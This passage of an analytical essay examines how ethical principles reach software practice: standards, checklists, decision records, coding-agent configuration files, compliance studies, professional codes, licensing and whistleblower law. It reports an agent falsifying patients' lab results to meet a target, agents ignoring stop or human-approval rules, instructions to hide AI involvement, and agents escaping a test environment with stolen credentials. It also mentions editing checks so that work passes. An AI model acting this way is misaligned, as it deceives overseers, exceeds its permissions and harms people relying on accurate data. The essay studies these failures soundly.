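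The links show where a requirement came from, not whether it is correct. IEEE 7000 doesn't set a figure for an acceptable gap, so a team could trace a limit of either two or six points to the same wish for a fair chance. The product may still be unfair even if the team followed the standard's process.

EDAP's developers object that the standard assumes a team can identify all the ethical issues before it writes any software. The lending model partly supports this objection, since nobody knew about the gap until the tests. But a team that had already agreed on a limit would have recognised the result as a failure at once, and the manager would have found it harder to present 94 and 88 approvals in every hundred as good news. A team can also reopen its register when a test reveals something new.

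*Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) cites systematic reviews that found growing interest in building human values into software but limited support for the stages after requirements and design. The dispute about the six weeks arises at one of those later stages.

Most research on the standard's methods covers the early steps. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, who helped lead work on the standard, compared the ideas people have in ordinary product planning with those they have when answering questions based on ethical theories. The questions brought out a wider range of values. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the finished products treat anyone better.

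### Cards and checklists

Most teams will not adopt a full standard for an ordinary product. ECCOLA, which Ville Vakkuri and colleagues developed in Finland, is a deck of 21 cards on themes such as transparency, data and accountability. Each card explains why its topic matters, lists questions and gives a practical example. At the start of a sprint, the team picks the cards that seem relevant. It keeps them in mind while working, makes notes, and checks at the end what it has done about the topics on the cards.

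The lending team might choose the cards on data quality, documenting trade-offs and people's ability to seek redress. These would remind it to record why it accepted a gap and to give refused applicants a way to appeal, but no card sets how large the gap may be. Picking cards keeps the effort manageable, though it also lets a team skip the awkward ones, the same cherry-picking that Gogoll and colleagues predicted for codes.

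Vakkuri and colleagues developed the cards through action research, in which researchers repeatedly test a tool with its users and revise it. This is a good way to find out whether people can use a tool, but without a comparison group it can't show how much difference the tool makes.

Some of the same researchers had previously tested RESOLVEDD, an older nine-step method from business ethics. It was designed for teaching undergraduates, and users apply whichever values or ethical theory they prefer. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) followed five student projects that were required to use it. The main finding was that the tool's mere presence made students take more responsibility for ethical questions, even when they had no desire to use it. Five projects are very little evidence, and the students may have been influenced by knowing that somebody would read their work. Still, the finding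 counts against the assumption that a procedure only helps people who believe in it.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist for AI systems with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The checklist covers a product from the first idea through definition, prototype, building and launch to later changes. Many items, such as deciding on fairness criteria, require discussion rather than a yes or no answer. When a team cannot do what an item calls for, it records why and what it plans to do about it.

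For the lending model, the order of the list matters most, because the team would have to define fairness before it had any test results.

Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners want from a fairness checklist and what might stop it from working, but they did not test whether teams that use one build fairer systems. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of people who already raise fairness problems at work. They also worried that colleagues would treat it as a formality.

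Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues studied the introduction of an ethics toolkit in a large European city's administration. They observe that little is known about how ethics toolkits, checklists and workshops affect the practitioners who use them.

### What practitioners say they lack

Aastha Pant and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners for *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2024). Most were reasonably familiar with AI ethics, mainly because of workplace rules and policies, and the principle they knew best was privacy and security. The practitioners found formal education only somewhat helpful in preparing them to apply ethics, and they reported difficulties related to both technology and people. If workplace rules are the main way practitioners learn about ethics, a procedure their employer adopts may reach many more of them than a professional code does.

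*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) is a much smaller but more detailed study, based on interviews with nine people who build, manage or govern AI systems. The interviewees described their companies' fairness initiatives as fragmented, unevenly applied and often disconnected from product design. They said they had to justify time spent on fairness to colleagues focused on deadlines and budgets. Several wanted common standards or outside oversight, such as the European Union's AI Act, and saw regulation more as a safeguard than a restriction. Nine interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but Malone-Gawu also cites the survey by Pant and colleagues as evidence that practitioners are unsure how to apply abstract principles under time pressure and frustrated by the lack of standardised oversight.

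Procedures such as CARE and EDAP address the uncertainty by giving a team somewhere to start, but they make the shortage of time slightly worse. EDAP's developers seem to have changed their emphasis on this point. An early summary, bidt's *Ethical deliberation for agile software processes*, said the scheme would fit into existing processes "without significant additional work". In a later interview with bidt, Jan Gogoll said that deliberation needs time, resources and incentives, and is difficult where a company cares only about efficiency and getting to market quickly.

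The later view is more believable. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) praises EDAP but argues that it assumes organisations are more capable than they are, because most cannot yet meet even the primary obligations they have set themselves. A firm that regularly misses its own security deadlines is unlikely to hold a careful discussion of universality every two weeks.

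Gogoll argues that AI coding assistants make human judgement more important, because they produce code quickly but bear no responsibility for its effects. They might also free up time for deliberation. Whether a team can use that time to deliberate or must deliver more features depends on its managers.

### Box-ticking and the value of a record

Critics of ethical procedures expect teams to follow them less carefully over time. At first a team discusses each question properly. After a few months, its members know which answers let the work continue, and they copy them from the previous form because that is much quicker than thinking. A manager who checks only that the form was filled in will not notice. EDAP is vulnerable to this because its developers reasonably accept that most backlog items need no ethical discussion, so somebody has to decide quickly which ones do. "Lower the required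 credit score by five points" looks like a minor technical change, but it could alter the error rates of both groups.

The best-known evidence about checklists comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals, and the share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. When Ontario later required hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined the results in 101 of them. The hospitals reported using the lists in nearly every operation, but the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without making the checks. Other possible explanations include Ontario's already low death rate and the first study's lack of a control group. Whatever the reason, the high rate of completed checklists was poor evidence that patients were safer.

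A surgical team can tell whether it has counted the sponges, but "Have we considered fairness?" is much easier to tick without having done anything, so the decay into box-ticking may well be worse in software ethics. There is little direct evidence of this, however. Malone-Gawu reports that good intentions weaken over time under vague policies and rapid development, which fits the objection but concerns company policies in general. Treude and colleagues mention both box-ticking and genuine commitment as things future research on written instructions for coding agents might find. The students who were required to use RESOLVEDD still thought more about ethics, at least for the length of a course.

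EDAP's developers have a reply that does not depend on everyone being sincere. Zuber and colleagues want a team to write down its reasons so that third parties can follow and check them. Even a reluctant team then leaves something that a colleague, a client or a regulator can question later. How much they can question depends on what the record contains. "Fairness considered: yes" gives a reviewer nothing to work with. An entry for the lending model might instead read as follows:

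> 14 March. The model wrongly refuses 6 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 12 per cent in group B. The bank received both figures on 12 March. We considered waiting six weeks, launching now, and launching with loan officers reviewing every rejection. We chose the last because we expect it to reduce wrongful refusals in both groups. Two of the five of us disagreed because group B will still do worse. We will test the retrained model on 25 April, and the bank will stop using the current one that day whatever the result.

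A reviewer can ask the bank whether it got the figures, check whether the officers reviewed the rejections, and see in April whether the bank switched the model off. The reviewer may also side with the two who disagreed. A manager who wanted to hide the gap would have to leave it out of the record or lie about it, and both are riskier than never having discussed it. Once the team has made its decision, the entry takes perhaps ten minutes to write.

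Records also have drawbacks. If people expect a hostile reader, such as a lawyer suing the company, they may write less honestly or discuss the real issues without recording them. A team can also decide first and write its reasons afterwards, and the record may look just like one from real deliberation. Dates help, because a limit the team recorded before the test is harder to explain away than one it recorded the day after.

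The reply also holds only if somebody reads the record. The investigators of the psychologists' interrogation guidelines learned who had written a crucial passage only about ten years after the meeting. Neither EDAP's eight phases nor CARE's four steps include an outside reader. A firm that wants its records to restrain anyone has to name a reviewer who doesn't report to the manager whose decisions are under review. The reviewer has to read a few entries each month, including some that the team marked as raising no ethical issue.

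## Can ethical principles be written as instructions for coding agents?

Codes, rulings and team procedures are all designed for software written by people. Much software now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with little supervision. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents have proposed nearly a million changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

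Developers direct these agents partly through configuration files. The best known is AGENTS.md, a plain text file that the agent loads at the start of a session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it. These files mostly contain technical information, such as how to build the program, but some ethical principles reappear in them as instructions.

### From a principle to a test

Treude and colleagues inspected 25 code repositories and selected six examples. In one, the developer instructs the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", such as keeping a human in the loop and being transparent. Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent could derive any particular behaviour from this, because the file doesn't specify when to involve a human or what to be transparent about.

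Another project's developers also ask for "ethical, and fair" systems, but they add a list of names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel. They tell the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes under different names. An agent can turn this into a working test, and a reviewer can see whether it did.

But the test covers only one kind of unfairness. Suppose the lending team's agent submitted the same loan application under each name. If the credit model never reads names, the results would be identical and the model would pass, even though it wrongly refuses group B twice as often as group A. To find that gap, the agent would have to compare error rates across thousands of different people. A developer who saw the name test pass might well conclude that someone had taken care of fairness.

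### What developers ask of their agents

Treude and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such instructions are in 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories. Two language models compared each section of each file with the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and a file was counted if either model found a match. Ethics-related statements appeared in 39.4 per cent of files and 61.5 per cent of repositories.

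Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 1,055 files themselves. The first version of their prompt missed about two thirds of the relevant files, so they added borderline examples to it. They estimated that about 85 per cent of the files the final version flagged were relevant, and that it found 89 per cent of the relevant files. The wrongly flagged files and the missed ones nearly cancel out, which would put the true share of relevant files at about 38 per cent.

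Gao and colleagues then read a sample of files for each principle to see what developers had actually written.

| Principle | Share of all files | Most common kind of instruction in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a human's approval before acting |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes and their consequences |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other sensitive data from leaking |
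| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid damage while working |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable for other languages and regions |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Report judgement calls so that people can object |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave the thinking and the authorship to people |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the burden on the project's community |

Most of these instructions are far more specific than anything in the ACM Code. They name an act, such as deleting files or publishing code, and often a step the agent must take first. Ethical content was also more common in files written for a particular job, appearing in 64 per cent of the files for subagents, which handle one delegated task, and 37 per cent of the general context files. This is roughly what we would expect if a principle is easier to make specific once the writer knows the task.

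But narrowing a principle can lose part of it. Of the 95 files in the accountability sample, 57 required approval before the agent acts, and only 15 required a human to review the result. A manager could approve the release of the lending model without seeing the error rates for each group. The stricter files come closer to what the engineers' board means by responsible charge, including one that requires a human to "review, understand, and be able to explain every change".

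Fairness loses the most meaning when written as instructions. Its instructions concern translation, disability and users with different levels of skill, and none of the 93 files in the sample addressed discrimination or bias. Instructions that do are rare, but the name test shows that they exist, and finding none in 93 files is compatible with up to about seventy such files in the whole collection.

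Developers also disagree about what transparency requires. Fifteen of the sampled files dealt with crediting AI for its work, and in six, developers told the agent to leave no trace of its involvement. These instructions are specific, but they may well conflict with the disclosure rules that many open-source projects now have.

The instructions mostly concern people close to the work. Gao and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the samples named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while 20 per cent named end users or society. This is partly because the files are meant to organise work inside a repository, and many of these projects are probably never used to make decisions about people. Some instructions also benefit people they don't mention. Still, developers who lose work because of an agent's mistake can add a rule the same day, an option that loan applicants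 don't have with a bank's configuration files. One settings file blocks a command that discards changes because it had "caused work loss multiple times".

That rule is also ordinary good engineering, and so are many of the others. Gao and colleagues counted an instruction if its content matched a principle, whatever the developer's reason for writing it. Plenty of people who have never read a code of ethics tell an agent to run the tests or keep passwords out of the code, and those instructions can still serve an ethical purpose. But the figures don't show that four developers in ten started from a principle and worked out what it required. Many were probably responding to something that had gone wrong, and the researchers matched their instructions to principles afterwards.

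### Whether agents follow the instructions

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey these files. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions of all kinds with the changes agents then made in real projects. They extracted 14,902 instructions and judged that 59 per cent were explicit and concrete enough to act on. Only 44 per cent were also checkable from the resulting files. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that looks for sloppy code), but the files don't show whether the agent ran it. Many instructions to ask a human first presumably have the same problem.

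Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 instructions. The average compliance rate was 60 per cent, but agents followed 54 per cent of the instructions every time and never followed 37 per cent. These figures are rough, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and about three in ten of the automatic checks did not test exactly what the instruction required. Only 18 of the instructions concerned security.

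Wording also affects compliance. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the files for 86 programming tasks and tested four wordings of it. The rule required the agent to mark every function it added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78 per cent of sessions when the rule was a direct instruction and 64 per cent when it began with "if". For the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 72 and 36 per cent, and compliance fell to 17 per cent when the rule was worded as a prohibition. Adding a reason made no difference with Opus 5 and reduced compliance with Sonnet 5.

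This complicates specification, which adds conditions and exceptions to a principle. A developer can often avoid the "if" by writing "mark every function you change", but exceptions are harder to reword. The experiment used only one sentence for each style, and a rule about markers has no ethical content, so the result may not apply to instructions about privacy or fairness.

Yang and colleagues tested rules closer to ethics by giving four agents 106 software problems from projects with rules about AI contributions. Agents often obeyed rules that added a step, and when a message pointed out that they had skipped a required check, they ran it in at least 90 per cent of cases. They hardly ever obeyed rules that required them to stop. In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined the work unprompted. When the researchers quoted the ban in the file that the agent loads, only GPT-5.5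 declined, in 3 of 30 runs. Even after a message named the broken rule and asked the agent to withdraw its work, the most compliant agent did so in 7 of 30 runs.

When a project's rules required agents to leave a step to a human, none did so unprompted. Each agent had only nine or ten such runs, so the true rate at which any of them would leave the step to a human could be as high as a third. But under accountability, developers most often ask agents to stop for a human. The test may be harsher than everyday use, because the user wanted the problem fixed while the project's rules forbade the agent from fixing it. There is less conflict when the same developer sets both the task and the approval rule.

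Some agents break rules that are clear and easy to find. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents ethical or legal limits together with a performance target. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial and could invite only those who met the medical criteria. Thirty patients met them, and the agent changed the laboratory results of the other 25 in the database and described this as correcting data. Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63 per cent for Grok 4.20. When the researchers later had models assess their own conduct, the models often rated it as unethical, so clearer wording would probably not have helped much.

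Training also affects whether a model follows its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models were more likely to break an instruction if it went against values such as security and privacy, which their training had apparently made strong. This is reassuring if a developer has bad intentions, but it also means that the file doesn't fully determine what the agent does.

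### Asking and preventing

Written instructions describe how an agent should behave, while some configuration mechanisms can enforce that behavior. A permission setting can stop an agent from opening the file that holds a project's passwords, or require a person's approval before the agent publishes code. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before the agent saves a change to the project's history, and it can block the change if it finds a password. Yang and colleagues conclude that project maintainers who are serious about a ban have to enforce it outside the agent.

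Few developers seem to use settings, hooks or connections to outside tools for ethical purposes. These made up only 1.4 per cent of the files in which Gao and colleagues found ethical content. The true share may be higher, since a line of code that blocks a dangerous command doesn't look like an ethical statement.

A hook can enforce only what a program can detect. The lending firm could use one to block any release that breaks the limits in its rule for the credit model. The agent must not be able to edit the hook or the test data, or it could pass by changing them. The hook would then apply even if the manager was in a hurry, though it would be no better than the limits written into it.

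### Language models and professional codes

A firm might rely on the model's knowledge of its users' professional duties instead of writing rules for each project. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that would breach specific clauses of 15 Russian-language professional codes. For instance, a psychologist might ask for a letter to parents with contents that the profession's code forbids. The benchmark paired each request with a harmless one set in the same situation, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything.

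Eleven of the 14 model set-ups wrote text that breached the clause in response to most of the improper requests. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided a breach in 85 per cent of cases and refused only 7 of the 279 harmless requests. Of 551 answers that contained a warning but no refusal, 400 still breached the clause.

The models did best on confidentiality, avoiding a breach in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for all other subjects combined. Anichkov and colleagues point out that general safety training already covers privacy, whereas duties such as disclosing a conflict of interest are more specific to the profession. The eleven weaker set-ups respected prohibitions twice as often as obligations. Requests to breach an obligation usually involve leaving something out of a text, which looks like ordinary editing. The manager in the lending-model case might, for example, ask an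 assistant to shorten the test report to its overall approval rates.

These results mainly show how far models have learned professional duties in training, rather than whether giving them the code would help. The method also can't cover most of a code. Of the 745 clauses that Anichkov and colleagues examined, a text by itself could breach only about one in five. The rest depend on what the professional does.

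Even a model that knew every clause of a professional code would need a way to handle conflicts between the profession's ethics and general ethics. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that a model's decision depends on four things: the professional ethics it has learned, its general ethics, which of the two takes priority, and the situation. One may always override the other, or the model may compromise between them.

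Their example is a model acting as a legal adviser whose client reveals that somebody may be in danger. One model might break confidentiality only if the threat is immediate, while another might do so for a vague one. A single test case would not distinguish them if the threat in it was severe. Asscher and Musolesi propose a series of nearly identical cases in which the threat grows step by step, to find where the model's answer changes. They have not yet run such a test.

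Developers could then move that point by further training. Asscher and Musolesi express the aim as a reward that the training tries to maximise:

R = α R_prof − β D

R_prof rises as the model's answers better fit the professional standard the developers want, and D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour. The weights α and β balance the two, so that the model handles confidentiality differently but otherwise behaves much as before. Someone has to decide where the threshold should be before calculating R_prof, so the formula does not help with that decision. Asscher and Musolesi accept that this choice is partly subjective.

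A researcher could run the same kind of test with the lending model by keeping group A's rate of wrongful refusals at 6 per cent, raising group B's from 6 to 12 per cent in small steps, and recording when an assistant drafting the report for the bank first insists on including the gap. Whether and when the assistant insisted would depend on its training rather than on anything the profession had decided.

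## Is the obstacle the wording or the practitioner's position?

A practitioner may know exactly what a code requires and still be unable to do it. The employer decides whether to release the product, who may see the test results, and whether the practitioner keeps their job. If this is the obstacle, clearer wording would change little. The Volkswagen engineers who took their objections to managers evidently understood the problem, and the company sold the cars anyway.

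### What concerned engineers feel able to do

David Widder and colleagues (2023) studied this in *It's about power*, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers on five continents. They asked engineers what ethical concerns they had had, rather than how they apply a given principle such as fairness. These ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineer's whole industry should exist.

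Many of these engineers had recognised a problem but could not resolve it. Personal insecurity, such as over money or immigration status, held some of them back, as did their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues conclude that practitioners need power, preferably collective power, to act on problems as well as help identifying them. Software engineers have more bargaining power than most employees, so others who work on AI systems may be in an even weaker position.

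The study doesn't show that wording is unimportant. It covered only concerns that people had already noticed, so an engineer who overlooked a problem because the code lacked a clear rule would have had nothing to report. How much wording can help also depends on the kind of concern. A clause can help an engineer who wants to disclose a fault, but it can't give an employee the power to close down a line of business.

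In *Whose Side Are Ethics Codes On?* (2020), Anne Washington and Rachel Kuo studied power in the codes themselves by analysing data ethics codes from companies and professional associations and interviewing community organisers. They found that the codes tended to treat consumers as the whole of society. They argue that putting consumers first may make the needs of more vulnerable people secondary.

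In the lending-model case, the firm's customer is the bank, not the applicants, who will never see the firm's test results. Provision 1.1 of the ACM Code partly answers the criticism by giving priority to the less advantaged, but a refused applicant has no practical way to invoke it. Better wording could name the people a system affects, but it would not give them a say in writing the code. ACM mainly consulted its own members about the 2018 revision.

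### Four differences from medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on principles close to the four classic ones in medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that this resemblance is misleading, because medicine's principles depend on institutions that AI development lacks.

| | Medicine | AI development in 2019 | Late 2026 |
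|---|---|---|---|
| Common aims | Doctors share the aim of the patient's health and have a legal duty to the patient | Developers answer to a company, and nobody has the patient's place | Little change |
| Professional history | Long-standing norms, revised after failures | Varied backgrounds and short codes with few specific norms | Little change so far |
| Proven methods | Ethics committees, boards and precedents | Methods studied mainly in universities | More methods, little proof |
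| Accountability | Licences, malpractice law and medical boards | Few sanctions outside areas such as data protection | More for companies, little for individuals |

The lack of a common aim is most directly relevant to the practitioner's position. Mittelstadt argues that without one, ethical decisions become a competition between interests instead of a joint effort. Hospitals also have budgets, but strict regulation limits how far they can sacrifice patients' interests to meet them. Mittelstadt adds that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. That is a little too strong, since an ordinary employee owes loyalty to the employer, but the effect is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives the directors more freedom but gives no new rights to an engineer who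 disagrees with them.

Medicine's norms often followed disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came after Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research came after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt thought AI development had been through no comparable disaster, but it may be going through one now. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its AI agents. But medicine's reforms came partly from outside the profession. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code, and Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974.

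Teams now have many more methods for applying principles, including IEEE 7000 and Madaio's fairness checklist, but nobody has yet shown that any of them makes finished products fairer. Mittelstadt also points out that people who agree on a principle need not agree on the rules derived from it. Even if everyone at the lending firm supports fairness, the firm still has to justify its two-point limit separately.

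Accountability has changed the most since 2019. California has a law, SB 53, on the most advanced AI models. Nolan reports that the state's attorney general has issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. These measures put pressure on employers, which fits Mittelstadt's recommendation to pay more attention to the ethics of organisations, since developers can only do what their organisation allows. Individual developers' professional accountability has hardly changed.

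### What ACM can do to a member

Anyone may report an ACM member for breaching the Code, normally within 180 days. Under ACM's enforcement procedures as of 2022, the chair of its ethics committee decides whether to pursue the complaint. If an inquiry finds a breach, the chair can recommend anything from counselling or a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with ACM or expulsion. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's governing council, where three quarters of all council members must vote for a sanction. The chair may instead offer a hearing before a panel of three, two of whom must agree.

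These sanctions could seriously damage an academic's career, but they are a weak threat to someone at a software firm. The manager in the lending-model case could keep working after being expelled from ACM, and ACM couldn't even expel a manager who had never joined.

ACM investigates few complaints under its Code. According to *After the Complaint* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), it receives 5 to 10 such complaints a year, of which 2 to 5 are within scope and have enough evidence to investigate. It receives about 100 complaints a year about publications, for problems such as plagiarism.

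Breaches may be more common than the low figure suggests. A complaint has to describe the facts in as much detail as possible, so an employee might have to break a confidentiality agreement to report a hidden test result. ACM can also decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, or if the matter is already the subject of legal action or a government investigation. These grounds probably cover many serious disputes between engineers and employers.

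Other practitioners learn little from the cases ACM does decide, because it keeps the proceedings confidential and may announce only the result. In 2023 an ACM committee proposed disclosing more about serious violations. According to Communications of the ACM, a law firm that reviewed the draft warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", and that readers might identify someone who wasn't named. The engineers' Board of Ethical Review largely avoids this problem because it interprets its code in cases about an anonymous "Engineer A" and doesn't punish anyone.

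### Should software engineers need a licence?

A licence restricts the employer as well as the professional. A doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising, and the hospital cannot give the work to somebody without one. If only a licensed engineer could sign the report on a credit model and one refused, the lending manager would have to find another willing to risk the same penalty. This would strengthen the refusal "as an engineer" that Davis describes.

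Mittelstadt calls it a "regulatory oddity" that societies license professionals who serve the public, but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Because AI developers vary so much, he suggests first licensing those who build high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A model that decides who gets a loan might also count as high-risk.

The main objection to licensing is the variety of the work. An examination needs an agreed body of knowledge, and it is hard to identify what both someone who trains credit models and someone who writes internet filters should have to know. ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. The American council of engineering licensing boards introduced a software engineering examination in 2013 and dropped it after 2019.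 Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings. The low turnout shows that there was little demand for a licence most employers didn't require, but it doesn't show that a compulsory licence would fail.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Mittelstadt notes that large teams in several countries often build AI systems together, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one person. Engineers deal with a similar problem by having one licensed engineer take charge of the design and seal it. A software firm could do the same, but the person signing would need the time and authority to check the work, or the signature would become a formality.

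Most American states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products from licensing. If lawmakers copied that exemption, a licence for AI engineers would leave out most employees of AI companies, the people it is supposed to help.

A licensing board also could not settle whether to launch the lending model before retraining it, because it would be unfair to take away someone's livelihood for choosing one of two options that the code supports about equally. A licence adds force only to provisions that are already fairly clear, such as the duty not to hide the test results.

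### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. About two months later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

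OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain publicly what they had done. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

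The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

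Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

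How the ACM Code applies depends on these disputed facts. If the researchers shared nothing confidential, they could report risks without breaching provision 1.7, on confidentiality. If they shared confidential information, they would need the provision's exception for reporting violations to "appropriate authorities". METR is not a public authority, but OpenAI had asked it to investigate. A careful reader might therefore conclude that the exception covers giving METR facts about the break-in, but not unrelated details about OpenAI's infrastructure.

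An engineer in this position can lose their job for breaking the employer's confidentiality rules, while failing to report a risk can at most lead to expulsion from ACM. The confidentiality rules may also be clearer than the duty to report. OpenAI calls its own policies clear, and the Code does not define "appropriate authorities". An engineer who is unsure how to reconcile the two duties therefore has good reason to keep quiet. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

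An earlier episode is better evidence that wording isn't the main obstacle. According to Constantin, the members of Congress wrote that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The letter cites the New York Times for this. If the account is accurate, the two employees knew which risk to report and whom to tell, and a clearer code would have added very little.

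### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this is little help to someone reporting an AI risk that no law yet forbids. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

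SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. At developers of the most advanced models, it protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

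| Disclosure | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A safety employee tells the state attorney general about a catastrophic danger | Yes |
| The same employee tells a manager with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The same employee tells a private safety group or a newspaper | No |
| An engineer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | No, though other laws protect reports of lawbreaking |
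| The practitioner in the lending-model case tells the bank about the gap | No |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. Protection against retaliation also doesn't oblige a manager to act on a warning, and a dismissed employee may find it hard to prove the company's motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can hardly tell who is right. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposed federal laws.

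The exclusion of private safety groups matters most for cases like the one at OpenAI. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to such groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more facts came out. There is a good case for some limit, because a private group may have no duty to keep secrets, and details of a company's infrastructure could help an attacker.

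The case against a complete exclusion is that outsiders often have no other way to learn about a problem. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that secrecy about proprietary algorithms prevents people from discovering discrimination, and recommends whistleblower protection alongside codes of conduct. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. As a compromise, lawmakers could protect disclosures about the matter under investigation when they are made to evaluators the company has appointed.

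### How wording can change someone's position

Defenders of clearer codes can reply that wording affects a practitioner's power, because a precise provision might protect their job. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor employed by a drug company objected to testing a medicine on patients because of its high saccharin content. After the company took her off the project, she left and sued. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that employees can sue over a dismissal that violates a "clear mandate of public policy", and that a professional code may sometimes express one. The doctor relied on the Hippocratic oath, but the court found that its general words did not clearly forbid the research, and she lost. A provision on testing drugs with disputed risks might have given her a better case, at least in New Jersey.

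Clear wording also matters to Davis's argument that a replacement would refuse as well. Suppose ten people at the lending firm could sign the test report, and the manager asks them in turn until one agrees to leave out the error rates for each group. If each agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the manager gets a signature with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

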